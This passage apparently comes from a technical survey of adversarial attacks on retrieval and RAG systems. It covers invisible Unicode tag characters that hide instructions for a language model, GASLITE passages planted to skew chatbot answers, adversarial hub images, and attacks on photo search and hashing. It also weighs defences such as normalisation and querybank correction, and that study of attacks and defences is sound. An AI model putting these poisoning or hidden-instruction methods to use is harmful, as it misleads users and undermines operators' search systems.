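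These edits suit an attacker who wants to bury a passage or get it past a filter. They are less suited to raising a passage for a chosen query, because breaking up words removes meaning that the encoder could have matched. Unicode "tag" characters are more promising. They mirror ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, but almost no font displays them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that several leading language models read them as normal text and follow instructions written in them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) compares five models and finds that Anthropic's are more inclined to decode tag characters, while OpenAI's are more inclined to decode a code made of zero-width characters. An attacker could use such characters to hide instructions for the generator in a caption. The hidden words may also affect retrieval, depending on how the encoder's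 tokenizer treats them. A tester can check this by looking at the tokens it produces.

The standard remedy is normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to a single form. *Data interference* (2025) describes the four forms that Unicode defines. None of them turns a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, because Unicode treats the two as different letters. A defender also needs the Unicode Consortium's lists of easily confused characters, which *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) warns that automated scripts restore such text only partly, and suggests turning it into an image and reading it back with character recognition. Deleting every invisible character would damage some legitimate text, since languages such as Persian use one of them to keep letters from joining. Even so, a program can list every unexpected character in an entry, so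 a defender who looks for these edits can find the ones readers miss.

There is no such list for pixels. A value of 121 is as valid as 120, and without the original image a program cannot determine which one the attacker chose. The closest equivalent to normalisation is compressing, resizing or blurring the image, which removes some of the picture along with some of the attack. The counterpart of perplexity would be a model that estimates how likely a pattern of pixels is in an ordinary picture. It would have to tolerate camera noise, compression and photo filters, and an attacker could optimise against it, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did against GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues argue that pixel attacks are harder to detect because they avoid unnatural phrasing and raised perplexity. That is a good reason to expect them to be harder to detect, but an altered image may still contain other statistical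 traces.

### When a text only has to look plausible

Someone who reads a newly planted passage has no earlier version to compare it with, so the passage only has to look as if it belongs there. How much this weakens the argument that altered pixels are harder to notice than altered text depends on what the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants to disrupt retrieval can ignore appearance, whether the alteration is nonsense text or visible noise. Zhuang and colleagues mention one exception, which is when an operator screens for altered documents.

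Poisoned text may not need to look normal to produce a false answer from a RAG system either. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches documents its users upload. They inserted ten GASLITE passages, made for a different collection, into the text of the Harry Potter books. The application retrieved at least one of them for 13 of 20 questions about the character, and seven answers turned negative. Users would not have seen the nonsense in the passages because the interface did not show the retrieved text.

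An attacker who knows the question may not even need optimisation. Filling the added part of the passage with the query put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the encoder. In such cases, an attacker who can write text for the knowledge base has little reason to alter pixels.

If users or editors do read the sources, the passage has to be fluent, which makes optimisation more useful. When Qian added the false sentence to a genuine passage without first optimising that passage, the result reached the top ten for only 38% of queries, compared with 85% for the full attack. An image gives less of an advantage if the picture itself has to display the false claim, as in Vis-Poison, because a knowledgeable viewer can spot the claim however well the attacker has hidden the pixel changes.

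Hidden changes are most useful in promotion, where customers look at the item itself. Ben-Tov and Sharif advertised an invented phone brand with ten passages in a collection of more than 8 million. The plain advertisement never reached the top ten results for unseen questions about phones, while the optimised version reached it for 76% of those questions. But a shopper who opened the optimised version would find a string of odd words after the sales pitch. An attacker can optimise a product photo in the same way without adding such a string. Altering pixels is also useful when the attacker can upload only a picture and the system writes the caption.

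### What epsilon leaves out

Most papers on image attacks report epsilon as their measure of concealment. Zhang and colleagues use it to keep the attacker's content recognisable and to make the image less likely to arouse suspicion. Their hub ranked first for 63% of captions at 8/255, 85% at 16/255 and 92% at 64/255, so an attacker gains little by going far above 16/255. These figures don't measure how many people would notice the change.

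Epsilon does not depend on where the changes fall. A change of 16 levels can be hidden by the texture in a photo of leaves, but may appear as grey or coloured speckle on a blank white page. White is already at the top of the scale, so any change lowers the pixel values and darkens or tints the page.

Epsilon can also be large when nobody would notice the change. If a page of black text moves one pixel to the right, many values along the edges of the letters change by 255, the largest amount possible, yet the page looks the same.

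Zhuang and colleagues attacked screenshots of document pages without setting an epsilon limit. One version changed only the pixels with the largest gradients, and the damage was still noticeable. Another added an optimised layer of noise that made the page look blurred, which they suggest users might blame on slow loading. In a third, they shrank the page slightly and altered only a margin around it. The margin pixels could take any value, but the content was untouched and every word stayed readable. This is an extreme change as measured by epsilon, although a reader might take the margin for an ugly border.

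A tester should therefore report epsilon, so that others can compare attacks, but measure visibility separately. The direct way to measure it is to show people altered and unaltered images, unlabeled, at the size and in the setting in which users would see them. The unaltered images are essential as a baseline, since Qian's readers flagged some genuine passages too.

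## Images that rank first for many text searches

An attacker who alters an image to match one text can make it rank first for that text. An image altered to match the average of many texts can rank first for thousands of unrelated searches, even though it fits each of them less closely than an image altered for that search alone.

### Matching one chosen text

In the ImageBind test described earlier, from *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang and colleagues altered photos to match wrong labels. With changes of at most 1/255, the wrong label became ImageBind's closest match for 93% of the photos. With changes of up to 4/255, it did so for all of them. By comparison, ImageBind matched only 67% of the unaltered photos to their correct labels.

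The alteration can mislead any program that uses the embedding. When the team passed the embeddings of photos altered at 16/255 to an image generator, a classifier recognised the attacker's label in 64% of the resulting pictures. It recognised the correct label in only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photos.

These tests compared one image with many labels, while a search compares one text with many images. The result should still apply to search, because the altered photos matched their false labels far more closely than genuine photos match their correct ones.

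An image made to match one caption does not match unrelated captions well. Two random captions have an average cosine similarity of 0.219 in ImageBind, so an image that matched one caption perfectly would score only about 0.22 with a typical other caption, compared with an average of 0.311 for a genuine photo and its own caption. An attacker who targeted one caption at a time would therefore need a separate image for almost every query.

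Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* that one image can match several texts. They targeted the titles of ten famous paintings, and in each round of PGD they raised the image's cosine similarity with whichever title matched it worst. The altered image reached cosines of 0.45 to 0.49 with all ten titles, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 between the real paintings and their own titles. A similar image made for 25 object labels scored higher than 99.8% of the real photos of those objects. For 975 labels that the team had not targeted, it scored higher than 89% of the photos on average.

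### Natural hubs

Some unaltered images also rank first for many searches they don't fit. Researchers call these images hubs and measure hubness by counting how often each item appears in the top k results across many queries. In a system that works well, the counts are fairly even. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) found very uneven counts in four text-to-video search models, with a few videos appearing extremely often and others never appearing.

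The cause is disputed. One explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, most points lie at about the same distance from the average of the data, but a few lie slightly closer. Those few are also slightly closer to everything else, which is enough to put them on many lists of nearest neighbours.

Natural hubs measurably harm retrieval. MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos, has five captions per image, so each image should rank first for about five captions. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with one CLIP model, an image ranked first for 162 captions. *TowerBridge* (2026) covers 21 CLIP models and reports that, for the median model, 28% of failed text-to-image searches on MS COCO returned a hub.

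A text can also be a hub, meaning that its embedding is close to those of many unrelated images. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) searched for such a text in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*. Slides from NTT (2026) note that a hub text is harder to find than a hub image because gradient descent does not work directly on words.

### Making a hub on purpose

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* gives a simple recipe. The attacker collects n sample queries, encodes them, scales each embedding qᵢ to length 1 and takes the average:

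c = (1/n) · Σᵢ qᵢ

The attacker then picks any image, such as an advertisement, and uses PGD to raise the cosine between its embedding and c. For an image embedding v of length 1, the average cosine with the sample queries is

(1/n) · Σᵢ v·qᵢ = v·c = ‖c‖ · cos(v, c)

Moving the image towards c therefore raises its average similarity to the queries, so each round of PGD needs only one target, however many queries there are.

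Zhang and colleagues tested this on a gallery of 5,000 MS COCO images, with 25,000 captions as queries. For each encoder, they made 100 hubs, each from a random photo and 100 random captions, with the perturbation kept within 16/255. They added the hubs to the gallery one at a time.

| Encoder | Right image first, no hub | Right image first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
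| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

AudioCLIP looks the most resistant, but it was also the worst at finding the right image, so it would make a poor replacement. Its results varied widely from hub to hub, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, compared with 3 for ImageBind. Hubs can also work on encoders the attacker has no access to, mainly when those encoders are similar in design to the ones used to make the hub.

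On ImageBind, an adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The natural hub is a correct match for a few of those 102 captions, but the adversarial hub is irrelevant to nearly all of the captions for which it ranks first.

### Why one image can beat the right ones

One image can rank first for many text searches because genuine pairs match weakly. In ImageBind, a photo and its caption have an average cosine similarity of 0.311, an angle of about 72 degrees. The average of all the captions, c, has a mean cosine similarity of 0.454 with the individual captions, or about 63 degrees. So c is closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photo is.

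PGD doesn't have to reach the middle exactly. The altered images had an average cosine of 0.392 with the captions, still well above 0.311. By the formula above, their cosine with c was about 0.392 / 0.454 = 0.86, or an angle of about 30 degrees. In a much larger gallery, more genuine photos would probably score above 0.392, so the hub would rank first less often.

The attack depends on caption embeddings sharing a general direction. Any two captions tend to have a positive cosine similarity, which is why ‖c‖ is 0.454. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out, c would have almost no length, and no image could be close to all of them.

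Freiberger and colleagues tested whether the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings, causes this weakness. They shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. The image that had scored higher than 99.8% of the real photos for its 25 labels now scored higher than only 2%. But a new image made for the shifted model scored higher than 45%. The gap therefore seems to explain a good part of the weakness, but not all of it.

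Shifting the embeddings further could backfire. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found that a large shift made CLIP assign more and more images to a few labels. The shift changes each label's score by an amount that depends on the label but not on the image, so some labels gain an advantage for every image. They studied only classification and say that closing the gap between image and text embeddings may still help search. But by the same algebra, the shift would raise or lower each gallery image's score by a fixed amount for every search, so an operator who tries this should check whether it creates new hubs.

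### What the attacker needs

The perturbation budget matters less if users see several results. At 8/255 instead of 16/255, the hub ranked first for many fewer captions, but it was still in the top ten for 96% of captions. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results at 10/255 or less. Their method raises the worst match instead of the average, which is harder, and they used a different encoder.

Using more sample queries made the hub more successful up to about 100. Beyond that, its success hardly improved, because 100 random captions already give a good estimate of the average of all 25,000.

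Aiming the image at an average of the captions matters. When Zhang and colleagues aimed instead at the medoid, the single real caption closest to all the others, the resulting hub ranked first for only 12% of captions. Even the most central caption has content of its own, which pulls the image away from the rest. Two other kinds of average, the geometric median and one that drops outliers, worked as well as the ordinary one.

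An attacker who can't see real queries can borrow some from elsewhere, with mixed results:

| Source of the sample queries | Hub first for MS COCO captions | Hub in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MS COCO captions | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Captions of short videos (MSR-VTT) | 35.8% | 76.8% |
| Captions of sounds (AudioCaps) | 10.6% | 41.9% |
| Descriptions of birds (CUB-200) | 4.8% | 23.0% |

Even the bird descriptions produced a hub that ranked first for about 1,200 captions, more than ten times as many as the strongest natural hub. An attacker who wants to disrupt search results may therefore need only a rough guess at what people search for.

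### Searches that start from a photo

Hubs do less well when the query is an image. Zhang and colleagues searched a gallery of 200 bird photos, one per species, using 5,724 other bird photos as queries. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, but it was in the top three for 40% and in the top ten for 88%.

The modality gap no longer helps the attacker when the query is also an image. In ImageBind, a random image and a random text have an average cosine similarity of 0.014, but two random images average 0.292, and two photos of similar birds presumably score much higher. A hub near the middle of the bird photos is closer to a typical query than most of the gallery is, but the few photos that closely resemble the query usually rank above it.

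The top-ten figure is high in large part because the gallery is small. The hub's median rank was about 4, so around three of the 200 photos ranked above it in a typical search. If the same share of a 5,000-image gallery ranked above it, the hub would be about 80th. Universal hubs therefore seem less dangerous for photo search than for text search, unless the gallery is small.

### Hubs for one word or topic

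An attacker who sells cars can target only searches about cars by averaging only those queries. Zhang and colleagues made word hubs for 100 words that name visible things and topic hubs for 1,000 clusters of captions.

| Type of hub | First for targeted queries | In top 10 for targeted queries | First for other queries | In top 10 for other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
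| Topic | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their average may not be close to any of them. A cluster's captions are close together by construction, so a topic hub can easily match them.

The topic scores come from the captions used to make the hubs, so the team ran a fairer test with sample queries from another dataset. They sorted both sets of captions into 300 shared clusters, made each hub from the other dataset's captions in one cluster, and scored it on the MS COCO captions in that cluster. The hubs ranked first for 91% of captions when the samples came from MSR-VTT, 97% with AudioCaps and 72% with CUB-200. The CUB-200 figure has no spread, so it may rest on a single cluster. Even so, topic hubs work on queries the attacker has not seen.

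A hub aimed at one cluster of captions ranks first for 8.6% of the 25,000 captions, or more than 2,000, although Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on other queries as a modest trade-off. That is about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub, and over 80 unrelated searches for every targeted one, since a cluster held about 25 captions. An operator who counted how often each image ranks first would notice the hub. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that does this kind of counting, including a separate count for items returned to queries of another type, such as images returned for texts. Word hubs are much harder to notice this way because each ranks first for only about 50 unrelated searches.

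### Querybank normalisation

Bogolin and colleagues designed querybank normalisation to correct natural hubs, and it needs no retraining. The operator keeps a bank of sample queries and measures how similar each gallery image is to all of them. An image that resembles every query in the bank then loses points in every search. For image j the corrected score is

score(j) = exp(β·sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(β·pᵢⱼ)

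Here sⱼ is the cosine between the user's query and image j, pᵢⱼ is the cosine between bank query i and image j, and β is a constant, usually 20. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β leaves the order of the results unchanged and shows what the correction does:

sⱼ − (1/β) · log Σᵢ exp(β·pᵢⱼ)

Each image gets a fixed penalty based on its similarity to the queries in the bank. Suppose the bank holds 5,000 queries. A genuine photo has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the user's query and with five bank queries, and 0.01 with the rest. A universal hub has a similarity of 0.39 with the user's query and every bank query. A topic hub has a similarity of 0.45 with the user's query and the five bank queries on its topic, and 0.10 with the rest.

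| Image | Cosine with the query | Penalty | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo | 0.31 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | 0.82 | −0.43 |
| Topic hub | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.11 |

The universal hub drops far below the genuine photo. Making it stronger would not help, because when an image is equally similar to every query, any increase in its cosine similarity raises its penalty by the same amount. The topic hub still ranks first because only five of the 5,000 bank queries count heavily against it, the same number as for the genuine photo.

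With the correction, the share of captions for which universal hubs ranked first on ImageBind fell from 85.1% to zero, and the hubs' median rank fell from 1 to 700. The right image ranked first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more than before the attack, because the correction also demotes natural hubs. But topic hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their targeted captions, and word hubs for 22.9%, down from 28.6%.

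The correction even made topic hubs harder to spot. They ranked first for 0.1% of queries on other topics, down from 8.6%, which removed most of the irrelevant results that might have alerted an operator.

The example suggests that adding many more queries to the query bank on topics attackers are likely to target would be a partial remedy. A topic hub is similar to all the queries on its topic, so its penalty would rise faster than the penalty for a photo of one particular thing. Zhang and colleagues tested a bank of typical queries without these additions, and an operator would have to guess the topics in advance.

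### Choosing the bank and keeping it current

The query bank used for the correction has to resemble what users ask. Bogolin and colleagues tested this on video search, where the right video ranked first for 14.9% of queries without correction. A bank of 5,000 captions from the same dataset raised that to 17.1%, but a bank of film descriptions lowered it to 11.6%. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports the same kind of loss with later methods.

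To prevent this, Bogolin and colleagues apply the correction only if the uncorrected top result also ranks first for at least one query in the bank. With the film descriptions, this version scored 14.9%, the same as no correction. Zhang and colleagues tested this version against hubs. A universal hub ranks first for so many queries that it will trigger the correction with almost any sensible bank, but a topic hub may never trigger it if the bank has no query on its topic.

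The other difficulty is that if an operator updates the penalties only once a day, each new hub goes unpenalised until the next update. The results above assume an update after every upload. Zhang and colleagues think this would take too much computation for a large system, especially since a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries.

That may be too pessimistic. A new image does not change the penalties of the images already in the gallery, so the operator only has to compare the new image with the queries in the bank and check whether it now ranks first for any of them. This is little work with the few thousand queries that gave Bogolin and colleagues good results, though it would be a lot with a billion.

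Chowdhury and colleagues offer a faster correction that subtracts a multiple of the image's average cosine with only its nearest few bank queries. A search index can find those over 100 times faster than a full comparison. But this version penalizes an image that is close to a few queries as much as one that is equally close to all of them. Universal hubs still ranked first for 3.3% of captions and reached the top ten for 45%, compared with 0% and 12% under the full correction. Zhang and colleagues did not design any of these hubs to evade a correction, and they expect an attacker who tried to would have more success.

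## Search by photo and search with hash codes

When a shopper searches with a photo, an attacker can alter either that photo or a picture in the shop's catalogue. Sellers control the pictures in their own listings, and a single alteration there affects every later search. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, consider sellers who raise their own product in the search ranking or lower a rival's. Lowering a rival's product is harder because the attacker has to change the rival's picture. The attacker could circulate an altered photo of a common product for rivals to copy, since sellers do reuse each other's photos.

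Altering the query affects only searches that use that photo, and the attacker has to alter it before it reaches the search engine. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a dishonest advertising company could intercept photos on their way to the service. An easier way is to publish altered product photos on web pages and wait for people to search with them. The attacker may also be the person searching. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face recognition system that matches an altered photo to somebody else's record.

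### Raising and lowering a product

The attacker wants to improve a product's position in the results, but a position is a whole number that changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a sum of comparisons. Let d be the distance between two embeddings, where a short distance plays the same role as a high cosine. To raise a catalogue image c, the attacker minimises

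loss = Σ_q Σₓ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x))

where q runs over the queries the attacker cares about and x over the images in the catalogue. Every image that is closer to the query than c adds the difference to the loss, and the others add nothing. If three products lie at distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 from a query and c lies at 0.8, the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Moving c to 0.6 cuts it to 0.1, and below 0.5 the loss is zero and c ranks first. To lower a product, the attacker swaps the two distances. To attack through the query, the attacker uses the same comparisons but alters q and leaves the catalogue alone. PGD does the minimising in every case.

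The team tested these attacks on Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 photos from eBay. The attacks had a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Positions are given as a percentage of the list, so 0% is the top and 100% is the bottom. The last two columns show the average position after an attack that covers one query or product, and after an attack that covers ten at once.

| Altered image | Goal | Before | One | Ten |
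|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue image | Raise | 50% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Catalogue image | Lower | 1.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Query photo | Raise | 50% | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| Query photo | Lower | 0.5% | 54.9% | 21.9% |

Some of these results look better for the attacker as percentages than they are in practice. In a catalogue of 60,000 images, 2.6% is about 1,560th place, where no shopper would see the product. Only the attack on a single query would help a seller much. Its result rounds to 0.0%, which puts the product among the first 30 on average. But the ten queries were random, and a seller who targeted ten similar photos would probably do better. Lowering a product's rank is much easier, because the product only has to fall off the first page.

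Altering the query works less well largely because the attack also had to keep the first five genuine results near the top, so that a search with a photo of a lamp would still return lamps. In a test on handwritten digits, dropping this condition moved the results the attack tried to raise from 6.3% to 0.2% of the way down the ranking, and those it tried to lower from 8.6% to 94.1%. On the eBay photos, the condition still let the genuine results fall as far as 3.3% on average, or about 2,000th place in a catalogue of 60,000, and a shopper would notice that they were missing.

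A seller with thousands of listings might prefer a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any photo. Zhou and colleagues computed one from 5% of their digit images and added it to a different 5%. It raised those images from the middle of the list to 18.5% of the way down on average, while patterns made for each image raised them to 2.1%. When the goal was to lower images, the universal pattern moved them only from 0.7% to 9.4%, while individual patterns moved them from 2.1% to 93.9%. The universal pattern worked about equally well on new images and on those it was made from, but handwritten digits resemble one another far more than product photos do. The individual patterns also had a budget of 77/255, and the universal ones presumably had the same. A change that large would be plainly visible in a photo. The test is therefore weak evidence that one pattern could work for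 all of a seller's listings.

### Changing the order of the first few results

Since shoppers click most on the products near the top, an attacker may gain enough by rearranging them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, alter the query photo so that a few chosen products appear in an order the attacker specifies. An operator would find this hard to notice, because every product still belongs in the results. If the attacker wants the order c₁, c₂, …, c_k, the loss is

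loss = Σ_{i<j} max(0, d(q, cᵢ) − d(q, cⱼ))

Five products form ten pairs, and a pair adds to the loss only if it is in the wrong order. A second term, the raising loss from the earlier attack, keeps the chosen products near the top of the results. Some orders are impossible. For example, if three embeddings are evenly spaced along a straight line, no query can be closest to the first, next closest to the third and furthest from the second.

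The team measures success by scoring each pair of products +1 if it appears in the desired order, and −1 if it appears in the wrong order or if either product is missing from the visible results. The average over all pairs, which they call short-range ranking correlation, runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. If the search returns A, E, C, D, B, nine pairs are right and one is wrong, so the correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If it returns A, E, D, C without B, six pairs are right and the four that include B count as wrong, so the correlation is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. When every product is visible, the measure equals Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings.

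Without the second term in the loss, an attack on Stanford Online Products with a budget of 4/255 reached a correlation of 0.93 for five products, but their average position fell from third to about 975th. With a strong second term, their average position was about sixth and the correlation was 0.45, meaning 72% of the pairs were in the desired order. An unaltered query gets 50% on average, because the team chose the desired orders at random. A tester who reports only the correlation over the full list would miss this trade-off.

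Zhou and colleagues also attacked the live services JD SnapShop (a large Chinese retailer's photo search) and Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, without access to either model. Such an attacker can try small random changes to the photo, see which ones improve the correlation between the returned order and the desired one, and use those observations to estimate a gradient. On JD SnapShop, they reversed the second to fifth results for a photo of traditional Chinese clothing with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The attack took 200 searches and about three minutes.

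That was a chosen example. They also ran larger tests with random product photos, random target orders and 100 searches per attack.

| Service | Budget | Products reordered | Attacks | Average correlation | Pairs in the desired order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 59% |
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 52% |
| Bing | 8/255 | 5 | 105 | 0.452 | 73% |
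| Bing | 8/255 | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | 58% |
| Bing | 8/255 | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | 50% |

The attack could partly reorder five products but had almost no effect on the order of 25. Larger changes to the photo did not help on JD SnapShop, where 1/255 or 2/255 worked best. At 16/255, almost all the chosen products dropped out of the 50 visible results. A change of 1/255 had little effect on Bing's results, possibly because Bing processes photos differently before encoding them. Both services may have changed their models since 2021, so the tests are better evidence that the method works with only a list of results than of how either service would respond today.

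### How hash codes work

Comparing a query with millions of embeddings takes time and memory, so some systems shorten each embedding to a hash code, a short string of bits. In deep hashing, a neural network f has K outputs, one per bit, and the system keeps only their signs:

b = sign(f(x))

Outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 both become +1, and an output of −0.3 becomes −1. A 64-bit code takes up 8 bytes, while an embedding of 512 numbers at four bytes each takes up 2,048. The system then ranks images by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. For codes made of +1 and −1, this is

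d(a, b) = (K − a·b) / 2

which a processor can compute very quickly.

Taking the sign of each output removes changes that don't cross zero. If an alteration moves an output from 0.8 to 0.2, the code and the ranking stay the same. But an alteration that pushes the output just below zero flips the bit, and attacks using perturbations of ordinary size can flip enough bits to overturn the search results.

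The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to improve the image. Attackers therefore replace it with the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. Designers of hashing networks do the same during training. Tanh is also nearly flat when the output is far from zero, so *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses tanh(α · f(x)) and starts with α = 0.1. For an output of 5, this raises the slope from about 0.0002 to about 0.08. The attack then increases α to 1 in steps over its second half, to bring the curve closer to the sign function.

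### Moving a photo away from the right results

HAG, the first attack on deep hashing, dates from 2018 and is untargeted, meant only to make the results wrong. It alters the query photo to maximize the Hamming distance between the new code and the original one. In the best case for the attacker, every bit flips, and the images that were closest to the query become the furthest away.

HAG uses only the photo's own code, although other relevant images may have slightly different codes. Wang and colleagues instead compute what they call a pharos code, which is close to the codes of the relevant images and far from those of the irrelevant ones, and move the photo away from that. In the simplest case, where every image counts as either fully relevant or irrelevant, their formula reduces to

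pharos code = sign( average code of relevant images − average code of irrelevant images )

If 60% of the relevant images and 80% of the irrelevant ones have +1 at some position, a majority vote among the relevant images would give +1. The pharos code has −1 there, because −1 is more common among relevant images (40%) than irrelevant ones (20%). The formula is quick to compute, while some earlier methods had to train a separate network to find a good code.

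Wang and colleagues compared the two attacks on three photo collections in which two images count as relevant to each other if they share a label, such as "dog". They measured mean average precision, so a lower score means a stronger attack. With codes of 32 bits, the scores were:

| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| HAG | 24.4% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
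| Pharos code | 15.2% | 11.5% | 9.4% |

The older attack already ruined the search, so the improvement matters mainly to testers, who need a strong attack to check whether a defence works. Longer codes gave no protection, as the pharos attack cut the score on MS COCO from 57.9% to 10.3% with 64-bit codes.

Moving an image away from its normal neighbours can also protect privacy. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, mention earlier work that altered private photos in a database so that searches would not find them.

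### Moving a photo towards a chosen category

A targeted attack makes the search return a category the attacker has chosen. Bai and colleagues give the example of a child who searches with an altered cartoon and gets violent images. Their attack, DHTA, builds an "anchor code" from several images in the target category, setting each bit to the value most common among their codes. It would be simpler to copy the code of one image, but that image may be untypical.

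If three images have the codes ++−−, +−−+ and +++−, taking the majority sign in each position gives the anchor ++−−. Its Hamming distances to the three codes are 0, 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Using +−−+ as the anchor instead would give distances of 2, 0 and 3, for a total of 5, and using +++− would give a total of 4.

No code can have a lower total than the anchor. Each bit adds to the total separately, by the number of codes that disagree with it, and the majority value always has the fewest disagreements. The anchor thus does the same job for hash codes as the average embedding does for an adversarial hub. With a for the anchor and x′ for the altered photo, PGD then minimises

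loss = −(1/K) · a·tanh(α · f(x′))

Bai and colleagues used nine images per anchor and a budget of 0.032 on normalised pixel values, which is about 8/255 if those values run from 0 to 1. They measured targeted mean average precision, which counts an image as relevant if it belongs to the attacker's category. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the results were:

| Query photo | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
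|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| With random noise | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Aimed at one image's code | 44.4% | 58.3% | 65.6% |
| Aimed at the anchor code | 63.7% | 77.8% | 82.1% |

Searches with altered photos returned images from the attacker's category more reliably than searches with unaltered photos returned images from their own, which scored 62.7% at 32 bits. This is probably because the anchor sits in the middle of the category's codes, while a genuine photo's code may sit at the edge. A better hashing network therefore offers no protection, and may even help the attacker, because it groups each category's codes more tightly.

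The same method works on a catalogue image because Hamming distance is the same in both directions. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who plants altered images in the database so that they appear in searches for a chosen category. In their example, a search for facial lotion returns an advertisement for a brand of beer.

### Generators and text guidance

DHTA ran 2,000 rounds of PGD for every photo. ProS-GAN, published in 2021, instead trains a generator, a network that turns a photo into its altered version in a single step, and a second network that learns the target codes. In *DiffHash*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) timed ProS-GAN on NUS-WIDE. Training took about ten hours, after which each image took 0.06 seconds. An attacker with many photos to alter would therefore prefer ProS-GAN.

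DiffHash, their own attack, needs no such long training but takes about 20 seconds per image. It chooses its target through text and avoids working on pixels directly:

1. A vision-language model writes short descriptions of an image from the target category.
2. A small network turns the text into a target hash code. The attacker has trained it beforehand on 5,000 images and their descriptions, so that a description gets nearly the same code as its image.
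3. The attacker converts the query photo into the compressed form that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, works with.
4. Over 30 rounds, the attacker adjusts this compressed form to bring its code closer to the target, with penalties for straying too far from the original.
5. Stable Diffusion turns the result back into a picture.

Liu and colleagues compared it with older attacks at a stated budget of 8/255. These are the targeted mean average precision scores for codes of 32 bits:

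| Attack | NUS-WIDE | FLICKR-25K | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 42.8% | 21.7% |
| DHTA | 36.1% | 52.4% | 29.5% |
| ProS-GAN | 74.3% | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| DiffHash | 80.0% | 62.7% | 59.4% |

The first row is well above zero because a photo in these collections can have several labels, so many images match the attacker's category by chance. A score of 62.7% on FLICKR-25K is therefore a gain of only 20 points. The baseline is even higher with some hashing methods. With HashNet, unaltered NUS-WIDE photos scored 62.0%, and DiffHash raised that to just 64.2%. On MS COCO, however, DiffHash raised the HashNet score from 24.1% to 53.4%.

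DiffHash's lead may be overstated for two reasons. The published algorithm has no final step that limits pixel changes to 8/255, so DiffHash may have changed some pixels by more than its competitors could. The older attacks may also have performed worse than they can. DHTA gained only 9 points on NUS-WIDE in this comparison, while Bai and colleagues reported a rise from 36.0% to 85.7% on the same collection with the same code length. The hashing networks differed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

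The more important claim is that DiffHash transfers well, meaning that images made with one network also mislead others. Liu and colleagues prepared images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on five other networks, but they don't name the dataset. DiffHash scored 61% to 67%, ProS-GAN 42% to 49% and DHTA only 10% to 12%, against 7% to 9% for unaltered images. All these networks are older designs trained for the same hashing task, so the figures are weak evidence about transfer to a modern encoder. Xiao and colleagues mention adding random noise while preparing the image as another way to improve transfer.

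### Training a network to resist

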